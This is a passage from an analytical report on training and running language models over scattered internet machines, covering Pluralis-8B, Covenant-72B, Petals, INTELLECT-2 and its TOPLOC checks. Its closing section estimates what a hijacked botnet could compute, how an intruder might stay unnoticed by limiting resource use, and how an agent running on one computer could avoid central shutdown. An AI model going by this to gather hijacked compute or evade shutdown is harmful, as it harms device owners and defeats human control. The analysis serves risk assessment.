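Because strangers could join, the developers also needed a way to detect useless or harmful updates. Repeating the work, as BOINC does, would have taken a lot of computing. Instead, a program called a validator applied a participant's update and measured whether the model got better at predicting a small sample of text. To catch people who had copied someone else's update, it also compared how much the model improved on the text assigned to that participant and on other text. This takes much less computing than training on millions of tokens, but it is a statistical test and could miss a subtle change.

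Covenant-72B did about as well as older data-centre models of similar size.

| Test | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65 billion) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

By the same calculation, K2 used about 15% more computing than Covenant-72B, and LLaMA-2-70B used about 75% more. However, LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues had better training text available. They also finished with a short phase on higher-quality material, including examples of people giving instructions. Better data could hide some of the quality lost to slow connections. To measure that loss, they would have to train the same model on the same text in a data centre.

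Prime Intellect also used an open network to train the 32-billion-parameter *INTELLECT-2* (2025), but this was done with reinforcement learning, which puts less strain on network connections than pretraining does.

### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B is the closest of these runs to training a large model on consumer GPUs. Pluralis trained it from 14 May to 23 June 2026 using Agora, its seven-stage pipeline system. Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10²² FLOP in total, about half as much as INTELLECT-1 used.

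Pluralis ran the first 5,000 steps on its own machines, then opened the run to the public. Over the 40 days, 176 people or organizations contributed 330 machines. Only about 60 took part at once because Pluralis capped the number, and the run reached that cap within two days.

Contributors came and went often. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 joins and 607 departures over about five weeks, including machines that left and came back. That is roughly 18 departures a day from a group of 60, or close to 30%, with an average stay of about three days. Ryabinin and Gusev expected only 5 to 20% of home computers to fail on a normal day.

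Training continued through almost all of this. Near step 40,000, a large group of contributors left at once, and the model's error rose but fell back within a few thousand steps.

Pluralis received 3.3 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted machines from only 208 of those addresses. Most rejections were because the run was full. More machines would not necessarily have helped, since each stage's machines train separate copies of its weights, and more copies are harder to keep similar. Pluralis decided not to add machines to the last stage for this reason, even though that stage was the slowest and held up all the others.

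Joining also took almost seven hours. A newcomer spent 400 steps receiving corrections to its outdated weights, then trained for another 100 before its results counted, and each step took about 50 seconds. SETI@home's computers were available for an average of about five hours at a time, so most would have gone offline before they finished joining.

### How efficient it was

The graphics cards had a combined rated speed of about 40 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic and processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per petaflop of rated speed, this was 63% of the throughput that H100s achieve when training a similar model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a data centre. At the data centre's efficiency, about 25 H100s could have done the same work. Renting them for 40 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $48,000.

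The middle stages, which were open to contributors, ran at about 20% of their hardware's rated speed, compared with 36 to 39% for the first and last stages, which Pluralis ran itself. Part of this gap was deliberate, because Pluralis kept spare machines in the middle stages so that contributors leaving would not slow the whole run.

Avraham and colleagues judged the model's quality by comparing its training loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, with that of a run on a dedicated cluster. The two losses stayed close, with the cluster's slightly lower. The cluster completed only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, so the losses can't be compared after that point.

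The cluster also used the same compressed activations and averaged a few weights at a time in the same way. The comparison therefore measures the harm done by unreliable machines and connections, but not any harm from the compression, which a data centre would not need. The final loss of 2.41 is also hard to compare with those of other models, because Pluralis had set the learning schedule for about 1.3 trillion tokens and stopped at 500 billion.

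### Whether the contributors' machines were in homes

Avraham and colleagues describe the machines as mostly consumer GPUs on internet connections. The entry requirements would still have excluded nearly all home computers.

| | Required for Pluralis-8B | Typical home computer |
|---|---|---|
| VRAM | At least 24 gigabytes | 8 to 12 gigabytes |
| RAM | At least 80 gigabytes | 16 to 32 gigabytes |
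| Download speed | At least 200 megabits per second | About 107 megabits per second |
| Delay | At most 80 milliseconds | 9 to 35 milliseconds |

Most homes could meet only the last requirement. In the Steam survey, 2.3% of users had a 24-gigabyte card, and few of those are likely to have 80 gigabytes of RAM as well.

Upload speed would be another obstacle. Before the run, Avraham and colleagues estimated that a contributor might need to send and receive 113 to 186 megabits per second, depending on the precision of the weights. That is two to three times the typical home upload speed. In tests with simulated contributors, connections of 50 and 100 megabits per second caused more failures when the machines averaged their weights.

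The contributors' machines had a median of 504 gigabytes of RAM. Ordinary home motherboards usually take no more than 256, so at least half of the machines were probably servers, many of them perhaps rented. This is inferred from the hardware, since the published figures don't show how many machines were in homes. The median download speed was 703 megabits per second, which fits either a server or a very good home connection.

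Of the 330 machines, 55% had one of two top gaming graphics cards, the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090. The rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. By late June, only about 40% of the machines taking part at any one time had one of the two gaming cards, and the L40S had become the most common model. Rented servers can also have gaming cards, so even that 40% may not all be home computers.

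Pluralis supplied much of the computing. It ran 44 machines, with eight in the first stage, 16 in the last and four in each of the five middle stages. The first and last stages had 30% of the pool's total rated speed. Their cards averaged 504 trillion FLOP/s, the rating of an RTX PRO 6000. If Pluralis used the same card in the middle stages, it supplied about 56% of the pool's total.

Pluralis's own machines also averaged the weights, because if a contributor doing this job left partway through, every machine in the stage would miss part of the average. Pluralis-8B is good evidence that different kinds of graphics cards can train a model together while many of them come and go, as long as there is a stable core of machines. It is much weaker evidence that home computers alone could do the same.

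Among machines that met the requirements, extra bandwidth made no difference. Machines with longer delays did less work, with the slowest group processing about 40% fewer batches per minute than the fastest. Delay may not explain all of the difference, since half of the machines with the shortest delays had L40S cards and most of those with the longest delays had gaming cards.

### What Folding@home's peak could have trained

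About 60 contributors is far fewer than volunteer computing has attracted at its best. To estimate how large a training run could become, Epoch AI took Folding@home's announced peak and assumed that a pool of the same speed trained a model for 100 days:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This total is nearly 700 times what Pluralis-8B used and similar to what was used to train GPT-4 or Llama 3. However, the announced peak was probably an x86-equivalent figure and probably included every device that had returned work in the past 50 days. The total is much smaller after correcting for both and for the hours when home computers are unavailable.

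| Speed used | FLOP/s | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Announced peak | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Converted to native operations | About 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Counting only devices active within three days | 0.53 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Available 61% of the time | 0.32 × 10¹⁸ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

The last figure is about an eighth of the first. With Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for 10,000 copies, the pool would do the equivalent of about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a data centre, slightly less than LLM360 K2 used. The pool would also have to stay at its peak for 100 days, and Folding@home's surge was temporary.

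The estimate could be too low because it uses native speeds for 32-bit arithmetic, and newer cards train several times faster with 16-bit numbers. But many cards in use in 2020 did not have this speedup. Diskin and colleagues had to train at 32-bit precision on the GTX 1080 Ti, a top gaming card from 2017, because it had no hardware for fast 16-bit training.

Utilisation is harder to correct for. Training programs run well below a card's peak speed, but the average speed that Zimmerman and colleagues assumed for Folding@home was already about a third of the GTX 980's peak, so reducing it again for low utilisation would probably count the loss twice. Time spent waiting for other machines would be a further loss.

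Memory would have been the biggest obstacle to training Pluralis-8B on Folding@home's graphics cards. The run required cards with 24 gigabytes of VRAM. The GTX 980 has 4, and hardly any home cards had 24 in April 2020. Almost none of Folding@home's 280,000 cards could have joined, however fast they were.

A pool of the same size would do better today. If 2.3% of its cards had 24 gigabytes, about 6,400 would qualify. An RTX 4090 is rated at about 165 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit training. Suppose each card reached 20% of that, as in Pluralis-8B's middle stages, and was available 61% of the time:

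6,400 × 33 trillion × 0.61 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a twentieth of Epoch AI's figure but more than twice the total for Covenant-72B. The estimate assumes that all 6,400 computers also have enough RAM and a fast enough connection, and that the software can use them together. Pluralis admitted about a hundredth of that number at a time. But the 24-gigabyte requirement comes from one system, and dividing a model into smaller stages might let more home cards take part.

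### How far these networks could grow

Epoch AI calculates that the computing used in the largest internet training runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and late 2025, or about 20-fold a year. The computing used for the leading data-centre models was growing about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect this to happen before 2030, because it would be hard to find enough hardware for the networks.

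Epoch AI estimates that the largest networks could become 30 to 3,000 times bigger. The lower figure is based on Folding@home's announced peak, so it depends on the corrections above. The upper figure is based on Bitcoin, whose mining equipment is worth about $30 billion. That much money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre, enough to train a leading model. If training runs also became longer, Epoch AI estimates that internet training could use 50 to 5,000 times as much computing as it did in 2025.

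The developers are more hopeful. Alexander Long (2024) of Pluralis argued in *Decentralized Training Looms* that open networks could eventually gather far more computing power than any single company, and so train the best models. He did not expect volunteers to provide it, since Folding@home's peak was less than a hundredth of the computing power Meta planned to buy in 2024. He hoped payment would attract much more hardware, as it had for Bitcoin. Bitcoin used an average of about 17 gigawatts of electricity in 2022, while Meta's 350,000 new H100s would use about 0.24 gigawatts.

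Bitcoin shows that a network can attract enormous investment without a central owner. But most of its miners use specialised chips that can't train AI models, and they often keep them in large warehouses, so its electricity use is little guide to how many home computers would join a training network. Long also has a commercial interest in the idea, since Pluralis is building such a network and wants its contributors to share in the value of the models. The organizations behind the other large runs have similar interests, and they published most of the evidence about how well those runs worked.

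Pluralis also has a technical argument for larger models. Avraham and colleagues expect slow connections to matter less as models grow, by the same reasoning as the square-cube law. They acknowledge that newcomers take longer to download larger stages, and that the limit on the number of copies applies to models of any size.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a leading model on ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. He thought several small data centres could do it. His view is at least partly compatible with Epoch AI's forecast, which covers pools of small data centres as well as home computers. The runs so far are consistent with his view, since the models with tens of billions of parameters needed servers.

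Recent growth has also been slower than 20 times a year. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, whose report came out 15 months earlier. That is about fivefold growth a year, the same rate as the leading data-centre models. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but at that rate internet training would not catch up.

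## Running finished models on scattered machines

Running a finished model takes much less memory than training it, and the machines don't have to exchange updates. If the whole model fits on one home computer, each request is an independent work unit, as in SETI@home. If it doesn't fit, several computers have to each hold part of it and pass data along for every token of the answer.

### Memory and speed on a home card

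The memory a model needs is

parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Most of the working memory is a cache. For every token in a conversation, the model keeps some intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token.

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, but people who run models at home often round them to 4 bits, or half a byte, which makes the models somewhat less accurate. The table shows the memory needed for the weights alone.

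| Model | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | 8-gigabyte cards needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, about the size of Pluralis-8B | 16 GB | 4 GB | 1 |
| Covenant-72B | 144 GB | 36 GB | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | 42 |

If the smallest model has the same design as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, its cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 2,048 tokens then needs 0.27 gigabytes for its cache, so the model fits easily on a typical 8-gigabyte card.

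To write one token, the card has to read all the weights and the cache from its memory. The arithmetic takes less time than the reading, so for a single answer the limit is

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The RTX 4060, a home graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, reads that memory at 272 gigabytes per second. This limits the small model to 272 ÷ 4.27, or about 64 tokens per second. Real programs are slower, but even half that speed is faster than most people read.

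A pool's total FLOP/s is therefore a poor measure of how fast it can generate text. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that compares AI hardware for inference by its memory and the links between chips as well as its FLOP/s.

Covenant-72B doesn't fit on the same card, and would run at no more than 7.6 tokens per second if it did. A computer with 64 gigabytes of ordinary memory could run the model on its processor instead, but most home computers have only 16 or 32 gigabytes. Modern desktop memory moves about 90 gigabytes per second, which would limit the model to 2.5 tokens per second.

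Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token, so the computer has less data to read. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses about 37 billion parameters per token, or 18.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The computer still has to store all 336 gigabytes, because the next token may need different experts.

### Sending whole requests to separate computers

Inference on one machine sends very little data over the network. The small model does about 16 billion operations per token, and a token is about 4 bytes of English text. That is 4 billion operations per byte, 250 times as many as SETI@home. The computer first has to download the 4-gigabyte model, which takes five minutes at the median home speed of 107 megabits per second, but it can then serve any number of requests.

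One card can also answer several requests at once. It reads the weights once for all the conversations, although each conversation needs its own cache. With eight conversations of 2,048 tokens, the RTX 4060 reads 6.15 gigabytes per step and can take at most 44 steps per second. Each answer slows from 64 tokens per second to 44, but the total rises to about 350.

Companies such as Vast.ai and SaladCloud already rent out idle consumer GPUs for 60 to 90% less than ordinary cloud services charge, according to *REACH* (Yu, Du and colleagues, 2025). Yu, Du and colleagues also simulated a network of such GPUs, which differed in speed and dropped out without warning. Their scheduling program raised the completion rate for high-priority jobs from 30% to 64%. More than a third still failed, so a user with urgent work would want to run spare copies of each job or use a more reliable supplier.

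Checking answers is harder than in SETI@home because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two computers can run the same model correctly and still answer a question differently. *WWW.Serve* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending a small share of requests to two servers and having other participants judge which answer is better. The server with the worse answer loses some of the credits it deposited. This discourages people from secretly running a cheaper model, but the judges can prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one.

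### How capable these models are

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one RTX 5090, a top gaming card costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best had been 6 to 12 months earlier. According to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki, the lag was 6 or 7 months on three measures that use test questions. It was 12 months on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

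The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of VRAM, four times as much as a typical home card. A model that fits in 8 gigabytes is weaker, so an ordinary home computer trails by more than these figures. The comparison is also more than a year old.

A newer Epoch AI result covers models of any size. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A model like DeepSeek-V3 needs dozens of home graphics cards, so this smaller gap is little help to someone with only one.

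Small models are still improving. In a talk published by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman forecast that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 would run a new, more efficient model that matches the large open model GLM-5.2, which would not itself fit on the card. This is one speaker's prediction, though he called it conservative.

### Splitting one model among eight homes

Suppose eight home computers, each with an RTX 4060, share Covenant-72B at 4 bits. Each holds 4.5 gigabytes of weights, and a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel from one to the next. As in a training pipeline, each computer runs its own layers and passes the output on. The last computer chooses the token and sends it back to the first, which cannot start the next token without it. One token therefore takes eight trips:

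8 × 50 milliseconds = 400 milliseconds

Even with infinitely fast cards, the chain could produce only 2.5 tokens per second. More bandwidth would not help much, because the messages are small. If each message holds 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, it is 16 kilobytes and takes 2 milliseconds to upload at 60 megabits per second.

The delay matters less when the computers work on many requests together. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, calculate the time for one trip as

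delay + (number of requests × bytes per request) ÷ bandwidth

The delay is the same for one request or 32, so the requests in effect share it, along with the time spent reading the weights. Leaving out the caches, the eight-computer example works out as follows.

| | One request | 32 requests together |
|---|---|---|
| Delay over eight trips | 0.40 s | 0.40 s |
| Sending the data | 0.02 s | 0.49 s |
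| Reading the weights | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Time per step | 0.55 s | 1.02 s |
| Tokens per second for each answer | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Tokens per second in total | 1.8 | 31 |

Total output rises 17-fold, but each person waits almost twice as long for an answer. A single answer cannot benefit in the same way, because each of its tokens depends on the one before.

Long questions cause a different problem. The model can process all the tokens of a question together in one pass along the chain, but the messages are much larger. For a question of 2,000 tokens, each computer has to send 33 megabytes, which takes more than four seconds at 60 megabits per second.

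Speculative decoding can speed up a single answer. A small model on the user's computer guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Suppose the small model sends 16 possible tokens each time and the large model accepts three on average. One request would speed up from 1.8 to about 3.9 tokens per second, ignoring the small model's own running time. With 32 requests at a time, the extra data would fill the home connections, and total output would fall from 31 tokens per second to under 12. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem in their tests, which mostly used 32 requests at a time. Speculative decoding was the best choice only on a 45-gigabit data-centre network, and their software switched it off at 500 megabits and below.

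Using fewer machines also helps. Two RTX 4090s, with 24 gigabytes of memory each, could hold Covenant-72B at 4 bits. With the same 50-millisecond delay, they would generate about 7 tokens per second, nearly four times as many as the eight smaller cards.

### Petals and its successors

Petals was the first well-known system of this kind. The user's computer finds a chain of servers that together hold all the layers of a model (*Petals*, 2022). In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues measured how quickly Petals ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters.

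| Hardware | Tokens per second for one answer |
|---|---|
| Three A100 data-centre cards in one server | 2.46 |
| Three servers with an A100 each, 1 gigabit per second, almost no delay | 1.71 |
| The same at 100 megabits per second | 1.66 |
| The same at 100 megabits, with a 100-millisecond round trip | 1.23 |
| 14 servers across Europe and North America | 0.83 |
| One A100, fetching the weights from ordinary memory | 0.05 |

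Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth slowed the answer by 3%, and adding the delay slowed it by another 26%. This agrees with the eight-computer calculation, in which delay slows a single answer the most.

The 14-server test is the closest to a real volunteer network. It used people's own machines and university servers, with graphics cards ranging from the RTX 3060 to the A5000, a workstation card. The servers generated 0.83 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take about 10 minutes. They could process existing text at 179 tokens per second in large batches.

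Petals also had to handle servers that disappeared partway through an answer, taking their caches with them. The user's computer therefore keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each part of the chain. If a server fails, another with the same layers can rebuild the cache from that copy. Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a smaller model, making one in every 1,000 transfers fail. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, Petals generated 7.8 tokens per second, compared with 0.5 for ordinary software that started again after each failure. When nothing failed, Petals was about 30% slower than the ordinary software.

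Later systems have mostly improved how the work is divided. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps each chain within one region and uses as few machines as possible, since every extra link adds delay. In tests running Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on seven top gaming cards, its best result was 0.40 requests completed per second, compared with 0.11 for an earlier system.

Tong and colleagues call these machines volunteer nodes, but the machines were in data centres, with only about 10 milliseconds of network delay between them. The model also didn't have to be split, because at 4 bits per weight it takes 16 gigabytes, and each of the seven cards could have held its own copy.

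Chen and colleagues built BloomBee on Petals for work such as processing large collections of documents, where nobody is waiting for an answer. They first measured Petals itself with three RTX 5090s in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Communication took 57% of the running time, compared with 18% for the same kind of setup in one data centre.

BloomBee reduces this by compressing the data without loss and by processing one group of requests while sending the data for another. At 20 megabits per second, it generated 67 tokens per second with a 30-billion-parameter model, 1.76 times as many as Petals. This total covered 32 requests, so each answer grew by about two tokens per second.

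For that test, Chen and colleagues limited the bandwidth between machines in a single cluster. At 500 megabits per second, a transfer took 7 milliseconds, almost exactly the time needed to send the data, so the test included hardly any of the network delay that occurs between real homes. BloomBee would probably be slower on a volunteer network.

Most of these systems need Nvidia cards. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) describes a system that divides a model among ordinary PCs using Intel's built-in graphics chips. More home computers could join such a system, though weaker machines would require longer chains.

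### Games for a central trainer

Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to improve the network.

Two open projects have used volunteers' computers to play the games their networks train on. Leela Chess Zero started in 2018, and the Go program KataGo opened its training to the public in 2020. A volunteer's computer downloads the latest network, plays games against itself and uploads the records. A central system trains on everyone's games and publishes a new network.

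Playing these games suits home computers for the same reasons SETI@home did. The games are independent, one download is enough for many of them, and the networks are small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. A slow computer doesn't hold up the others, because games from a slightly outdated network are still useful. Both programs became some of the strongest in the world at their games.

A server can replay a game to confirm that the moves were legal and the result was correct. Checking whether the right network chose the moves is harder. However, both projects also play matches between old and new networks to measure their strength, and a new network weakened by bad data would lose these matches.

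### INTELLECT-2 and the checking of reasoning traces

Prime Intellect divided the work similarly when it trained *INTELLECT-2* with reinforcement learning. Contributors' machines generated reasoning traces, the model's written attempts at each problem, and a trusted central cluster used them to update the weights. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part.

The problem set contained 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems. In each round, the machines produced 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. An attempt scored 1 if the mathematical answer was right or the program passed all its tests, and 0 otherwise. If all 16 attempts at a problem got the same score, the scores didn't show which attempts were better, so the trainer discarded all 16 and the machines produced more. Partly for this reason, the contributors did about 4.5 times as much computing as the central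 cluster.

Prime Intellect could not trust strangers to run the right model, so it developed a check called TOPLOC. For every 32 tokens, the contributor's machine recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values. Prime Intellect's machine then ran the finished text through the model and compared the fingerprints. Checking is up to 100 times as fast as generating the text, because the model can process all the existing tokens at once. If each check takes 1% of the original work, the pool keeps 99% of its output, compared with half under plain replication. TOPLOC also tolerates the small rounding differences between graphics cards that made BOINC's comparisons difficult.

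Other checks dealt with particular ways to cheat. A contributor could save work by ending an attempt early, so the model had to have assigned at least a 10% probability to stopping there. To prevent contributors from choosing easy problems, the software calculated each machine's problems from its network address and the round number. Prime Intellect checked a random sample of submissions and penalized and expelled any contributor who failed. The check on reported scores was weaker because it only required them to fall within set limits.

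TOPLOC made it harder for ordinary home computers to take part, because it rejects work from a model rounded to fewer bits. At 16 bits, the weights take 62 gigabytes, which would fill most of three 24-gigabyte cards. The machines also had to download new weights throughout the run, which took an average of 14 minutes at about 590 megabits per second. At the median home speed, each download would take 77 minutes. The trainer finished a round about every 22 minutes, so a home computer's weights would already be three or four rounds old when they arrived. In a test with a much smaller model, Prime Intellect found that weights up to four rounds old did no harm, so this delay is close to the limit of what it tested.

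INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on following instructions. QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. INTELLECT-2 is therefore stronger evidence that scattered machines can supply usable training data than that training on such data makes a model much better.

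Epoch AI reports that SYNTHETIC-2, a later Prime Intellect project to generate training data, divided a model among several machines in a chain. Nobody was waiting for the text, so slow individual answers did not matter much.

### What such a pool could be used for

Scattered home computers are well suited to producing large amounts of text with a small model. Suppose 100,000 of them each generate 32 tokens per second, half the RTX 4060's limit for one answer, and are available 61% of the time. Together they would generate about 170 billion tokens a day. They could translate documents, sort messages or create practice problems, as long as a small model is good enough for the task.

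They are also useful for parallel search, in which many computers try the same problem and a program checks their answers. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and 10,000 almost always produce one. Repeated attempts are useful for problems such as finding a program that passes a set of tests. They fail if the model has no chance of finding the answer or if nobody can recognise a correct one. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance is usually lower.

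Many small agents could also work at once. An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. Agents with separate tasks and their own copies of the model don't need to wait for each other. The quality of the model may be a bigger obstacle. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave some of its own work to six models, including the two that led its capability index. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Models that fit on a home graphics card would probably do worse, and running more of them would help only with tasks that divide into easy parts.

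A very large model split among home computers is a poor choice for both quick answers and long tasks. An agent might have to write 100,000 tokens, one after another, to finish a job. The small model on one RTX 4060 could do this in 26 minutes at its maximum speed, while Covenant-72B on eight of them would need about 15 hours. If each computer stayed available for five hours on average, as SETI@home's did, one of the eight would drop out about every 38 minutes. The chain would need a replacement computer and a rebuilt cache about 24 times before the agent finished.

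## What changes when the machines are hijacked

The capacity estimates so far assume that owners lend their computers willingly. A hijacked pool would contain weaker machines, most of them would run for fewer hours, and the authorities could try to shut down whatever coordinated them. The intruder's main advantage is not having to persuade owners to join.

### Different machines

People chose whether to volunteer, and those with powerful computers were more likely to do so. The 700,000 devices in Anderson's count had 560,000 graphics cards between them.

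Hijacked machines are a different mix of devices from volunteered ones. Trend Micro's *The Industrialization of Botnets* describes a botnet, RondoDox, that takes over equipment at the edge of a network, where connections are often fast. Another, RedTail, targets the security appliances that companies use to keep intruders out. These devices rarely have a graphics card. A home router usually has less than a gigabyte of memory, so it couldn't hold even the 4-gigabyte language model that fits on a typical gaming card. Attackers can use the router's fast connection to flood a website with traffic, but the connection doesn't help it run a model.

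The number of hijacked devices can be a poor guide to their computing power. Graphics cards supplied 88% of Folding@home's native speed at its 2020 peak, so a pool with as many devices but few graphics cards would lack most of that speed.

RedTail's operators make much of their money by mining the cryptocurrency Monero, so some criminals now use hijacked machines for computation, which Storm's controllers hardly did. But mining is a long series of independent guesses, much like distributed.net's key search, so it is little evidence that the same machines could run or train an AI model.

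### Owners who would object

Besides installing the program, volunteers kept their graphics drivers working, left their computers on and put up with the heat and noise. If a graphics card draws an extra 200 watts for 61% of the time, the average availability of SETI@home's computers, it uses about 1,070 kilowatt-hours a year. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs the owner $160. A volunteer has agreed to pay this, but the owner of a hijacked computer would have good reason to investigate the loud fans and slower games.

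The more computing an unwanted program does, the more likely the owner is to notice and remove it. An intruder would gain little by ignoring the limits that BOINC lets volunteers set on processor use, memory, network traffic and hours of the day. Without those limits, the availability of SETI@home's computers would have risen from 61% to about 73%.

Hijacked machines might also leave the pool sooner, because owners and security software remove the program. If they stayed for 30 days on average, a pool of one million would need about 33,000 new machines a day to maintain its size. SETI@home needed about 1,400 a day to maintain a pool of 325,000.

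An intruder would also get no technical help from the owners. Volunteers wrote some of SETI@home's 86 app versions and reported problems on its forums. A program for hijacked machines would have to work on equally varied hardware without that help.

Cheating might be less of a problem, because owners who don't know about the work have no reason to fake results for credit. But faulty hardware would still return wrong answers, and an investigator who discovered the program could send back false ones on purpose, so the intruder would still need to check results.

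### Coordination that others can shut down

A BOINC project needs a server that anyone on the internet can reach. If the server fails, the volunteers' computers keep trying to contact it at increasing intervals, and work resumes when it returns. Police can seize an intruder's server, or its hosting company can disconnect it, and the hijacked machines may then have nothing to do even though they still function.

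A network without a central server would be harder to stop. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that a true peer-to-peer network, in which the machines organise the work among themselves, might offer no obvious place to intervene. But no training system was fully peer-to-peer when the paper came out in 2025.

Pluralis-8B, trained a year later, still depended on its organiser. Pluralis controlled which machines could join, assigned them to parts of the model, stored the saved copies that newcomers downloaded, and averaged the weights on its own machines. Avraham and colleagues say they want a system with no central organiser but acknowledge that this run was not decentralised.

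The machines that trained Pluralis-8B also needed public internet addresses so that others could contact them. Many home routers block incoming connections. BOINC avoids this problem because the volunteer's computer always starts the connection, but that is much harder when machines have to keep exchanging data with each other during training.

Inference needs less coordination if each machine has the whole model. A central server may still have to hand out requests and collect the answers, but an AI agent that runs entirely on one computer might not need the server.

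### No need to recruit

Recruitment limited volunteer computing more than anything else. Most computer owners had probably never heard of it, and Folding@home needed a pandemic and worldwide publicity to pass a million devices.

An intruder avoids this limit. By some counts, the Storm botnet had already passed a million machines in 2007, and a million is only 0.05% of the 2 billion consumer computers in Anderson's estimate. The volunteer record is therefore a poor guide to the largest number of machines an intruder could gather, but a better one to how much useful work each machine might do.

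The owners pay for the hardware and electricity whether their machines are volunteered or hijacked. An intruder might therefore accept a pool so inefficient that no company would pay to run it.

### What remains of a million hijacked devices

The estimate below starts with one million hijacked devices of all kinds. It excludes those that lack a usable graphics card, enough memory or a fast enough connection, then allows for the hours when the rest are unavailable. All the percentages are assumptions, because good measurements of hijacked machines' hardware are hard to find.

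| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices with a usable graphics card | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| Of those, enough memory for inference | 20% | 40% | 75% |
| Of those, a good enough connection for inference | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Cards in machines with enough memory for joint training | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Of those, enough upload speed for joint training | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| Hours available | 10% | 30% | 60% |

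The middle figure for graphics cards assumes that 40% of the devices are PCs and a quarter of those have a usable card. In the low case, 10% are PCs and a tenth of those have one. In the high case, 80% are PCs and half of those do.

Inference with an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits requires 8 gigabytes of VRAM. About three-quarters of the Steam users in IT之家's report had that much, which gives the high figure. Nearly any connection is fast enough, since the model downloads in under an hour even at 10 megabits per second.

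The figures for joint training are based on Pluralis-8B, which requires 24 gigabytes of VRAM and 80 gigabytes of RAM. The high figure of 2.3% is the share of Steam users with a 24-gigabyte graphics card, which is generous because some of them may not have enough RAM. The upload shares are low because joint training could need two to three times the typical home upload speed.

| Machines remaining | Low | Middle | High |
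|---|---|---|---|
| With a usable graphics card | 10,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Suitable for independent inference | 1,600 | 38,000 | 300,000 |
| Running inference at any moment | 160 | 11,400 | 180,000 |
| Suitable for joint training | 0 or 1 | 75 | 3,680 |
| Training at any moment | None | About 23 | About 2,200 |

In the middle case, about 1% of the million devices would be running a small model at any moment. At 32 tokens per second each, they would generate about 32 billion tokens a day. The low and high cases give 0.4 billion and 500 billion.

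This total leaves out ordinary processors. In the middle case, 300,000 of the PCs have no usable graphics card. If half of them had enough memory, were available 30% of the time and produced 3 tokens per second, they would increase the total by a little over a third.

A much smaller number of data-centre cards could do the same work. If each home card handled eight conversations at once and reached half its theoretical limit, the 11,400 machines would generate about 2 million tokens per second. An H100, which reads its memory at 3,350 gigabytes per second, would generate about 5,000 tokens per second if it handled 64 conversations at once and also reached half its limit. About 400 H100s could therefore replace the whole pool, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $19,000 a day. On these assumptions, one server with eight H100s could do the work of about 20,000 hijacked devices.

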